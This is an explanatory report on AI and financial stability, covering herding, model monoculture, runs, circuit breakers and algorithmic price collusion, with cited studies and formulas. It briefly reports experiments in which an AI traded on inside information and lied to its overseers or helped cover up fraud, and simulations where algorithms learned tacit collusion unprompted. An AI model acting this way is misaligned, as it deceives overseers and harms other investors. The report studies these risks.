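# AI and finance: how AI could make parts of the financial system fail, and how finance could reduce AI risk

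## How do AI and finance affect each other's risks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can make parts of the financial system fail, for example when many firms trade on the advice of similar models or when an attacker uses AI to break into a bank. Finance can also change how companies build AI, because these companies need investors and insurers, and lawmakers could apply to them some rules originally written for banks and exchanges.

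### What the financial system does and how it fails

The financial system carries payments, lends to households and businesses, and moves savings into investment. It also spreads risk. For example, thousands of homeowners pay insurance premiums so that a family whose house burns down is not ruined. Part of the system fails when it stops supplying one of these services, such as when card payments do not go through or a sound business cannot renew its loan. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes a stable system as one that absorbs shocks rather than amplifying them. A bank can therefore go bankrupt without a systemic failure, as long as other banks take on its customers. The system can also fail when every firm in it looks well run, because the firms' actions may be dangerous in combination.

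Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some firms or in some markets spreads until the financial system can no longer function. In 2008, for example, losses on American mortgages spread through banks in many countries and cut off credit to businesses that had nothing to do with housing.

Trouble often spreads through leverage, which is investing with borrowed money. Leverage multiplies gains and losses. If a fund buys $100 million of shares with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, it loses half of its own money when the shares fall by 5%. Its lender may then make a margin call, which is a demand for more cash or collateral after a leveraged investment has lost value. The lender might want $5 million by the next morning, and if the fund does not have the cash, it must sell shares. Forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell is called a fire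 sale. For example, the first fund's sales might push the shares down another 3% and trigger a margin call at a second fund.

Sellers in a fire sale lose less if they sell early. *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a set of lecture slides by an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm whose banks had to sell its holdings when it collapsed. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse and Nomura, the slowest, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

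The same logic explains runs, in which people rush to withdraw money from a bank or fund because they expect others to withdraw first. A bank that has lent out its deposits as 25-year mortgages cannot repay every depositor at once, so even a false rumour gives each depositor a reason to withdraw quickly. Runs and fire sales both involve an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not make the decision that caused it. For example, a fund that dumps its shares to save itself lowers the price the next fund can get, and does not compensate that fund for the loss.

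An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as trades or payments, with little human direction. For example, a company might let one read and pay its invoices. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intends. Danielsson gives the example of an experiment in which researchers told an AI system to maximise profits and obey securities law. The system traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers.

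### How financial firms use AI now

The newest central bank figures on AI use come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Generative AI, which produces text or code, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of deployments.

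These percentages depend heavily on who answers the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the questions changed between 2024 and 2026, so the rise is only a rough guide to growth. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a wider government survey from early 2025, which found that just 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. Across the economy, large firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, which probably explains part of the gap.

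Whether AI advises or acts matters more for financial stability. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full Bank of England questionnaire had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to do things like execute trades or initiate payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times.

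The pattern is similar in the European Union, though some of the evidence is older. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, reports that banks most often use AI for tasks such as customer support, fraud detection and money-laundering checks. Asset managers use it mainly to inform investment decisions that people make, and the few funds that advertise their use of AI have done no better or worse than their peers. Among insurers that answered a 2024 survey, 50% used AI in non-life business and 24% in life insurance. The use of AI in bank treasuries, the departments that manage a bank's cash, bears directly on runs, and Danielsson says these departments are already among the largest users of AI in banking.

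The 2% figure for autonomous agents understates how much AI already influences financial decisions. It counts firms rather than money, and the ten largest users in the survey ran 62% of the AI systems that respondents rated as highly important, so a policy change at one big bank could matter more than caution at fifty small firms. It also leaves out conventional trading algorithms, which have long executed trades under fixed rules without anyone approving each one. And the distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts may offer little protection, because people may follow advice too readily. Cecchetti and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew that their advice came from AI followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests.

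### The two directions

AI could damage the financial system in several ways. Trading systems that rely on similar models could all sell at once and turn a fall in prices into a crash. Trading algorithms could learn to collude or break market rules without anyone telling them to. AI agents that manage cash could pull it out of a bank or fund within minutes. Attackers could use AI to disable a bank or payment system, and a fault at one shared supplier could stop many banks from working on the same day. AI companies could earn too little to repay the debt that funded their data centres, leaving their lenders with losses. Financial authorities (central banks, supervisors and market regulators) could lack the tools to detect these problems in advance. Officials have raised several of these concerns. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed AI-related cyber risk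 alongside AI companies' rapidly growing use of credit and a sharp rise in hedge funds' leverage. In August, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned G20 finance ministers about cyberattacks and a bursting AI investment bubble, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Governor Warns of AI-Driven Financial System Risks* (2026). The Bank's November assessment discussed agents at different firms that respond to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports.

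Finance also offers several ways to influence AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Investors decide which developers get money and on what terms, though they may have little reason to consider harm to outsiders. Disclosure rules could make developers publish what they know about their models' risks, which share and bond prices might then reflect. Courts could hold developers liable for damage, insurers could charge careless developers more, and catastrophe bonds could cover losses too large for any insurer. Investors in these bonds earn higher interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Lawmakers could adapt capital requirements, which make a bank's owners provide a minimum share of its funding so that they absorb losses first, or circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. They could also set up a self-regulatory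 organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* suggests using payment and other financial systems as chokepoints to monitor and control agents. The reason to look to finance is its long experience with systemic risk, which an article in INSEAD Knowledge recommends as a starting point for technology regulation. Another article, on interest.co.nz, likens the AI industry's concentration and single points of failure to those of finance before 2008 and treats the bank rules that followed as a guide.

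### Five sources of systemic risk

Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk to five sources, all of which can exist without AI. They see moral hazard, taking more risk because someone else bears the loss, behind all five. Limited liability caps bank shareholders' losses at what they invested, and deposit insurance removes most depositors' reason to check what the bank does with their money. The table pairs each source with one way AI could worsen it.

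| Source | How trouble spreads | How AI could worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Banks owe money on demand but hold loans that they cannot sell quickly | A viral deepfake about a bank could start a run |
| Common exposure | Many firms face the same risk, such as a wave of mortgage defaults | Firms that use the same models take similar positions |
| Interconnectedness | One firm's default hits its lenders, then their lenders | A few AI providers become hubs that link many firms |
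| Lack of substitutes | A critical service has few suppliers, as with card payment networks | High costs keep new AI providers out and make switching hard |
| Leverage | Rising prices make borrowing easier, and falling prices reverse the process | Similar reactions to news make booms and busts larger |

The report also matches eleven existing features of AI to these sources. The difficulty of monitoring complex AI systems worsens all five sources. Concentration among AI providers and the uniformity of their models each worsen four. These counts don't measure how much damage a feature could do, and Cecchetti and colleagues caution that a feature that worsens two sources could be more dangerous than one that worsens four.

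### Does AI create new causes of crises?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI mostly amplifies old causes of crises. They name three that have driven crises since 1763: excessive leverage, the flight to cash and other safe assets under stress, and opacity, which keeps firms and authorities from seeing where the risks lie. They start from the premise that a financial firm maximises profit subject to not going bankrupt. Danielsson says elsewhere that a firm pursues profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day, when it hoards cash and sells what it can.

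They formalise that day as a game. After a shock, each investor chooses to run or to stay. Running pays zero. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if no crisis follows. A crisis follows if the share of investors who get out exceeds the system's resilience, θ, which nobody observes exactly. The solution is a threshold, θ*, and the system fails whenever its resilience lies below it. Human investors are slow and get out only with probability *p*, while AI investors always get out. If AI investors make up a share µ of the market, then

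θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − µ)*p* + µ]

Suppose, for illustration, that staying costs half of what it can bring in and that slow investors get out 60% of the time. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.3. It rises to 0.4 if half the investors are AI systems, and to 0.5 if all of them are. A financial system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore survive with only human investors but fail if half were AI systems, even though its fundamentals are the same. The difference comes only from speed, because faster investors complete more withdrawals, and each one leaves the remaining investors worse off and gives them more reason to run.

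When each investor's private information becomes more accurate, the threshold stays where it is, but behaviour changes more abruptly around it, so that nearly all investors stay when conditions are just above the threshold and run when conditions are just below it. Shared information is more troublesome, because if AI systems draw on the same data, a public signal can coordinate them. The same underlying conditions can then produce either calm or a run, depending on what each investor expects the others to do.

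Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably lower day-to-day volatility but make extreme events worse, because the systems that absorb small shocks may all withdraw from the market in a large one. If they are right, a long calm period is weak evidence that AI trading is safe. It may even add to the danger, because firms come to trust AI more in ordinary times, and each crisis differs from those in the training data.

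The model cannot show whether AI also creates new causes of crises. It represents AI only through speed and information, in a run that could happen without AI, so it could only have shown amplification. It also leaves out suppliers, so it cannot represent the failure of a shared AI provider, which fits the European list of five sources better than the list of three causes. An earlier VoxEU column, *How AI can undermine financial stability*, argued that AI both worsens existing channels of instability and creates new ones, and included misalignment among the channels.

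Whether misalignment is a new risk depends partly on how it is defined. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November 2026 that people have always delegated to agents whose aims differ from their own, Legal 500 reports. The problem does seem old, but the usual remedies seem less suited to AI. Firms restrain human traders with bonuses and the threat of prison, and Danielsson and Uthemann point out that such incentives lose their effect on an algorithm that responds only to its objective.

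The amplification thesis describes AI well when the AI mostly advises people, as it does in most firms today. The thesis is less certain to hold for autonomous agents. The blog Money and Banking (2024) gives the same account of current AI, but predicts that agents could soon act too fast for people to step in, and that only AI systems of comparable speed could then protect the financial system.

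## Could AI trading systems cause a market crash?

AI trading systems could cause a market crash if enough of them sold in response to the same news. This would push prices down, and the lower prices would make them sell more. Economists know this mechanism from crashes that did not involve AI. They are much less certain how strong it would be with AI, because the estimates come mostly from theoretical models, simulations and laboratory experiments.

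### How one signal becomes a crash

Suppose that 50 funds use the same AI model to read company announcements, and the model misreads a cautious statement from a large bank as a sign of heavy losses. The funds could all try to sell at once. With 50 unrelated models, a few funds would make this mistake and a few others would be too optimistic, so the sellers would find buyers. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk: A Unified Model* (Meng and Chen, 2026) shows formally that independent errors average out as the number of investors grows, but a shared error does not.

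Economists call reliance on the same or very similar models, data or suppliers a monoculture. It can arise even if every fund builds its own model, because models trained on the same price histories and news feeds may learn the same patterns.

All 50 funds now sell the bank's shares at once. This is an example of herding, in which many investors make the same trade at the same time. Their orders reach market makers, firms that offer to buy shares at one price and sell them at a higher one, earning the difference. A market maker that has bought from 20 sellers in a row holds a lot of shares that are losing value, and the next seller may know something the market maker doesn't, so it offers a lower price, buys less, or stops trading. A $10 million sale that would have lowered the price by 0.1% in the morning might now lower it by 1%.

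The fall then creates new sellers. Many funds hold less of an asset when its price swings more. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) models a fund's ideal position, ignoring trading costs, as its expected return divided by the variance of returns and by its aversion to risk. If volatility doubles, variance quadruples, and the fund wants to hold only a quarter of its old position even though its forecast hasn't changed. Funds with leverage also get margin calls. AI systems that use recent prices as an input may treat the drop as more bad news. The falling share price can also make the bank's lenders nervous, which may weaken the bank and make the original misreading partly true.

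Qiu and Han also suggest why such a market might look safe before a crash. Systems that analyze the market in similar ways would tend to trade in the same direction, so prices would trend smoothly and measured volatility would be low. Low volatility would then encourage each fund to build a larger position. This would fit Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction that ordinary days would be calmer and extremes would be worse.

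### Why different forecasts may offer little protection

Qiu and Han argue that a supervisor who looks for a monoculture by comparing what different funds' systems predict could miss it. They divide a trading system into two parts. The first turns raw market data into a set of features, called a representation, and the second weighs those features to forecast returns. Two funds could license the same foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) for the first part and each train their own second part. If one fund gives more weight to recent trends and the other to company profits, one may buy on an ordinary day while the other sells. But if the shared part does not capture signs of trouble in the market for short-term loans, neither fund can react to them, whatever weights it uses.

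The two kinds of similarity are related by an inequality:

forecast distance ≤ *C*₁ × (difference in weights) + *C*₂ × (representation distance)

Both distances are averages over many possible states of the market, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. When two funds' representations become identical, the last term becomes zero, and only their different weights can make their forecasts differ. The inequality gives only an upper bound on disagreement, so it does not prove that the funds will agree in a crisis. Because the forecast distance is an average, it would still be large if two systems disagreed on 990 calm days but agreed on the ten days when everyone wanted to sell.

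Qiu and Han propose testing this by simulating two groups of agents whose forecasts differ by about the same amount, but giving only one group similar representations. They predict that both groups would behave alike in calm conditions, but that after a series of large shocks, the group with similar representations would sell in a more synchronised way. Qiu and Han also expect the danger to begin well before the representations become identical. The paper reports no simulation results, so these are still hypotheses. If they are correct, a fund would gain little diversity by switching between vendors that had adapted the same foundation model.

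In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a related conclusion about AI agents by treating a shared foundation model as a common exposure. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, about one agent fails each year. If the fault is in the model they share, all 100 fail together about once a century. With 1,000 agents, the share that fails each year from independent faults would be more predictable, but a fault in the shared model would make all 1,000 fail at once. These numbers are illustrative, as are Nagaraj and Lee's own, and they leave measuring real systems as an open problem.

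### How large could the amplification be?

Meng and Chen offer a formula for how much AI enlarges the worst price errors:

*M* = 1 / (1 − φρβ/λ′)

*M* is a multiplier. It compares the average gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value in the worst cases with the same gap in a market without AI. The paper defines the other symbols as follows:

- φ is the share of institutions that use AI, from 0 to 1.
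- ρ is the correlation of their AI signals, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
- β is the strength with which price errors feed back into fundamentals, for example by changing the value of collateral or the cost of credit.
- λ′ is the effective price impact, or how far an order moves the price once traders and market makers take the feedback into account.

The fraction φρβ/λ′ is roughly the share of each round's error that carries over into the next. If it is 0.4, an initial error of 1 leads to further errors of 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, and the total approaches 1.67.

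With ρ = 0.8 and β/λ′ = 1, if half of all institutions use AI, the fraction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and *M* is 1.67. If all of them do, the fraction is 0.8 and *M* is 5. A shock that would have pushed a price 4% away from fundamental value without AI would push it 6.7% away in the first case and 20% away in the second. Doubling adoption triples the deviation because *M* grows without limit as the fraction approaches 1. If any of φ, ρ or β is zero, *M* is 1. In this model, similar trading alone adds volatility, but it becomes self-reinforcing only if prices affect fundamentals.

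Meng and Chen's own estimates of *M* are much lower than 5. They put φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and get a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54, which means AI makes the worst losses 18–54% larger. These figures imply that β/λ′ is between about 0.36 and 0.83. If every institution used AI and the other values stayed the same, *M* would be between about 1.3 and 2.

The paper also defines λ in two conflicting ways. Its list of symbols defines λ as price impact, the inverse of market depth. But *M* rises when λ′ falls, so under this definition amplification would be worst in the deepest markets, the opposite of the spiral described above. Elsewhere the paper calls λ market depth, which makes the formula match the spiral. Meng and Chen's claim that AI accelerates the danger by eroding liquidity depends on the second definition, but their derivation uses the first. The worked example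 holds β/λ′ fixed, so the inconsistency doesn't affect it, and *M* still rises at an increasing rate with adoption.

The choice of φ matters even more. Meng and Chen count institutions that use AI, whereas only about 2% of the firms in the Bank of England's survey had given agents broad autonomy. With φ at 0.02 and their highest values for the other parameters, *M* would be about 1.01. The effective φ depends on how often people follow the AI's advice, which neither number measures. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects agents in the near term to work mostly as supervised assistants or carry out trades within tight limits. That would keep the effective φ low only if the supervisors sometimes disagreed with the AI.

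### What the market data show

The multiplier is theoretical. So are Meng and Chen's claims that markets could suddenly become a monoculture and have trouble escaping it because human analysts would lose their skills. The paper's data are quarterly reports of share holdings that large American investment managers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The full set covers 10,957 managers and 99.5 million holdings between 2013 and 2024.

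The portfolios of managers with at least $500 million became slightly more alike. On a scale from 0 (no shared holdings) to 1 (identical portfolios), average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 between late 2016 and 2022. It reached 0.131 during the COVID-19 crisis in 2020. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

These changes are real, but AI may not explain much of them. Index funds grew over the same years and a few technology companies came to dominate the American stock market, which would also make portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen try to separate these causes statistically, for instance by checking that the pattern holds among managers with no index-tracking investments, and describe the result as suggestive. The comparison also ends in 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about the language models that funds have adopted since.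 Quarterly holdings also cannot show who sold first during a crash that lasts 20 minutes, and the figures for price moves within a day come from the paper's own model.

Meng and Chen provide some evidence on whether leverage or shared signals caused the trouble. Leverage should make funds diverge under stress, because some must sell sooner than others, while shared signals should keep funds that use AI as close together in a crisis as in calm times. They found that differences in returns grew by 41% under stress among institutions without AI and by 8% among those with it, and the 8% increase was not statistically significant. This fits the shared-signal explanation, but the sample contains few crisis quarters.

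In their simulation of 500 institutions and 1,000 traders who buy and sell at random, the largest fall in prices was 13.8% when 10% of institutions used AI with weakly related signals (ρ = 0.3), and 39.8% when 90% used AI with strongly related signals (ρ = 0.7). But when institutions could choose whether to use AI, adoption rose from 10% to about 40% and stopped there, short of the full monoculture in the theory.

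### Do language models follow the crowd?

Investors can also make the same trade because they copy each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models do this. They use "herding" more narrowly than above, to mean ignoring one's own information to follow the market. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run the same experiment in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London, so Hansen and Lee could compare the models with people.

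In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white or blue, that points to the right value 70% of the time. In each of eight periods, every trader says what they would do with each signal, and a computer picks one of them to trade. The others see whether that trader bought, sold or did nothing, and the price adjusts. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

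They ran two main versions. In the first, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed, the price reflects all past trades correctly, and following the crowd is never profitable. In the second, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that the value has changed, so the price moves too slowly. After several purchases, the asset may be so cheap that buying is profitable even for a trader with a bad signal. The table's breakdown of the professionals' choices comes from a newer version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026). It leaves out outright errors, and trades that ignored the signal when there was no crowd to follow or oppose, so some columns add up to less than 100%.

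| Share of decisions | Professionals, herding never pays | AI, herding never pays | Professionals, herding can pay | AI, herding can pay | AI told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Follow one signal, refuse to trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Follow the crowd whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Trade against the crowd whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 7% |
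| Refuse to trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The AI agents followed their own signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and never followed the crowd unless the researchers told them when to. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in fewer than 40%, less often than the professionals. The professionals didn't herd much either, so the gap in herding was only about five or six percentage points.

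The models' independence made the market more stable, but it was partly a mistake and cost them money. In one round, four of the six previous traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, based only on the signal's accuracy. A trader who also learned from the earlier purchases would have valued it at 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, and would have bought in both cases.

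Hansen and Lee also asked the models to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profit, but that changed little. The agents began to herd when told outright in the prompt that following the crowd was the best choice in that situation. Their average payoff then rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. No real fund could write such a prompt, because nobody knows in advance when following the crowd will be profitable. But a fund that trains its agents on profits might indirectly teach them to herd, since herding raised payoffs so much in the experiment.

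The experiment also cannot settle the question of monoculture, where many firms rely on one model, which Hansen and Lee deliberately leave aside. It gives each agent a separate signal, so agents that follow their own signals often trade in different directions. In a monoculture, the shared model would produce the signals, and agents that followed their own signals would all make the same trade. Following their own signals, which looks reassuring in the laboratory, would then do nothing to prevent a crash.

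In another variation, Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing their usual meanings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. The older model's agents all failed in the same way because they were copies, which shows how identical models could fail together. The newer model's result suggests that better models may avoid this particular error. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the much stronger systems that firms can use now.

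The transcript of the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) shows researchers disagreeing about herding at a conference in May. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, described simulations in which AI systems watch the whole market and adapt to each other's trades. When these systems made up about 6% of the market, or even less, trading quickly became synchronised and the market had repeated crises. In separate tests based on seven historical episodes, including the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis, language models overreacted to trivial events and underreacted to serious ones.

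Kedrosky called this work purely experimental, and the 6% figure should be treated with caution. Algorithms already account for an estimated 60–80% of share trading, according to research that Meng and Chen cite, yet markets are not in constant crisis. If the simulation is right, the danger must come from something most of these algorithms lack, such as the ability to observe and learn from each other in real time. Kedrosky's real-world example came from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had been profitable to bet that any given listed word would not appear in a politician's speech. About two hours later, many AI-written programs were making the same bet. This shows how quickly AI can crowd a trade, but the result was that an easy profit disappeared, as it should in a healthy market.

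Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, gave a reason to expect less herding. Two funds with the same algorithm can reach different conclusions if they feed it different data, and one online marketplace offers investors more than 4,000 data sets. Foucault hadn't studied the question directly, and he also saw a risk of more herding, because algorithms increasingly learn from prices that other algorithms have set. His argument for less herding is strongest for funds that buy unusual data and build their own signals. It applies less to funds that use language models, because those models have been trained on much the same text before a fund adds its own data.

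### What earlier automated failures show

The best-known crash involving automated trading was on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, traced this "flash crash" to a large sale in a volatile market. A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its algorithm to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

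High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm counted these trades as volume and sold faster. Other traders withdrew, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent. The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

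The flash crash shows that automated selling and vanishing liquidity can reinforce each other faster than people can respond. It provides little evidence about monoculture, because the firms involved used different programs with different aims, and simple rules were enough to cause the damage. An AI system might have detected the price collapse and stopped selling, or it might have sold sooner.

In 2012, a software error nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders. In late July, the firm installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an obsolete program, which new orders accidentally switched on when the code went live on 1 August. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent out millions of unwanted ones. In 45 minutes, the firm traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC. It survived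 only because other investors rescued it.

Some share prices swung wildly that morning, but the market as a whole did not crash, because other firms traded normally and many profited from Knight's mistake. This shows why diversity among trading systems matters. If a faulty update went to a foundation model that 50 trading firms relied on, there might be too few unaffected firms left to take the other side of their trades. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a shock that hits every agent at the same time.

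A closer precedent for monoculture is August 2007, when several funds that used statistical models to pick shares lost heavily over a few days while the overall market barely moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against others with similar portfolios. The funds' models were far simpler than today's, but they had led to similar trades without the funds copying one another. Leverage made the losses worse, which is why it is rarely possible to isolate the effect of algorithms in such episodes. It is also hard to isolate in the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei index on a single day in August 2024. Meng and Chen cite the fall as an example of algorithms reacting alike, but many investors were also unwinding trades funded with cheap borrowed yen.

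### Can circuit breakers stop an AI-driven crash?

Exchanges already have safeguards against very fast falls. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts apply only to falls before 3:25 p.m. After the flash crash, regulators added price bands for individual shares. Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if it cannot return to its normal range within 15 seconds. Brokers must also check orders before they reach an exchange, and a properly designed check would have stopped Knight within seconds.

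These rules apply whether a person, a simple algorithm or an AI agent is selling, so they should catch many AI-driven crashes too. A pause is most useful when the selling rests on a mistake, because people can check the facts and look for bargains, and much less useful when the selling reflects real weakness. Hansen and Lee similarly argue that circuit breakers work better against panic than against herding that is sensible for each trader. A pause also won't help much if the same models resume trading with the same assessment of the market, or move their selling to markets without a common halt, such as currency markets.

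Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested in 2026 that AI agents might need market-wide limits. Existing checks on orders apply to one firm at a time, so 50 funds could each stay within their own limits while together selling more than the market could absorb. A market-wide limit could cap their combined effect, but someone would have to know which orders came from AI agents and decide whose orders to refuse once the agents reached the cap. Firms would also have a reason to describe an agent as only an adviser to a human trader, so that its orders wouldn't count toward the cap.

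Other measures would take effect before a crash begins. In Meng and Chen's simulations, capping how heavily institutions could rely on AI rather than human judgment reduced volatility by 26%, more than any other single rule they tried. Requiring more diverse models helped only modestly. Nagaraj and Lee consider diversity more important. They argue that monitoring and emergency stops cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so authorities should limit dependence on any one model in advance. Their argument is strongest for irreversible harm. Exchanges can sometimes cancel mistaken trades, as they did after the flash crash, but they cannot easily restore a fund that has gone bankrupt in the meantime.

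Halts can also speed up the selling they are meant to stop. If a market is down 6% and trading will end for the day at 7%, anyone who may need cash has a reason to sell immediately, and those sales can push the fall to 7%. This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the market reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it did so again, after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule. China's two thresholds were unusually close together. American markets hit their 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the next one, at 13%, so wider gaps may reduce the problem.

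AI could make this rush to sell worse. An agent can continuously track how close the market is to the threshold for a halt and sell in the last second before trading stops, and similar agents may all pick the same second. Rules that only slow traders down carry a related risk. In Meng and Chen's simulation, these "speed bumps" made the worst outcomes worse because the fast AI traders withdrew and the slower traders could not replace the lost liquidity.

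## Could trading algorithms collude or break the law without being told to?

In simulations, trading algorithms have learned to compete less with each other, which raised their profits at other investors' expense. Nobody told them to do this, and they had no way to communicate. In staged tests, AI models have also traded on inside information and helped cover up fraud. It is much less clear how often either would happen in real markets, and such cases may be hard to deal with under the law.

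### How an algorithm learns to keep prices high

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each sets either a high or a low price every week. If both choose the high price, each earns $10,000. If both choose the low price, each earns $5,000. If only one chooses the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns $14,000, while the other earns $2,000. In any week, the low price earns more whatever the rival does, so firms that consider only that week's earnings end up with $5,000 each.

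Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, can instead keep prices high. Suppose both firms use such algorithms and charge the high price. One algorithm cuts its price for a week and earns $14,000. Its rival has learned that a firm that has just cut its price tends to keep it low for another week, so it cuts too, to earn $5,000 rather than $2,000. Then both go back to the high price. The first algorithm has earned $19,000 over the two weeks, when leaving its price alone would have earned $20,000. After enough experiments like this, it stops cutting. Economists call this tacit collusion, because customers pay as much as if the firms had agreed on the price, even though they haven't.

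Most studies of it use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for each action in each situation (here, last week's two prices). After every action it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and δ is the value today of a dollar earned next week. The last term includes the cost of next week's price war in the estimate for this week's cut. If δ is 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200, in thousands of dollars. A cut that the rival responds to is worth slightly less, 14 + 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 200 = 199.25. If the rival ignored the cut, it would be worth 14 + 0.95 × 200 = 204, so the high price would not last.

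Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran this kind of experiment with 15 possible prices. Two Q-learning algorithms ended up with profits about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other responded by cutting its price by about 13%, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's long-run profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which could not retaliate, set almost competitive prices. This is good evidence that retaliation kept the prices high.

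### Two routes to collusion in trading

In a securities market, investors with good information collude by trading less on it. Suppose two funds both know that a share priced at $50 is worth $60, and that every million shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 million shares, the price rises to $56.67, and each earns about $11.1 million. If each buys only 2.5 million, the price stops at $55 and each earns $12.5 million. Colluding earns the funds 12.5% more, but the people who sell to them get less per share, and the price ends up further from the share's true value.

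*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether algorithms would learn to hold back like this. In its simulated market, two Q-learning algorithms act as speculators and are given an asset's value. They trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and other investors who respond to the price but not to news. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders but not who placed them.

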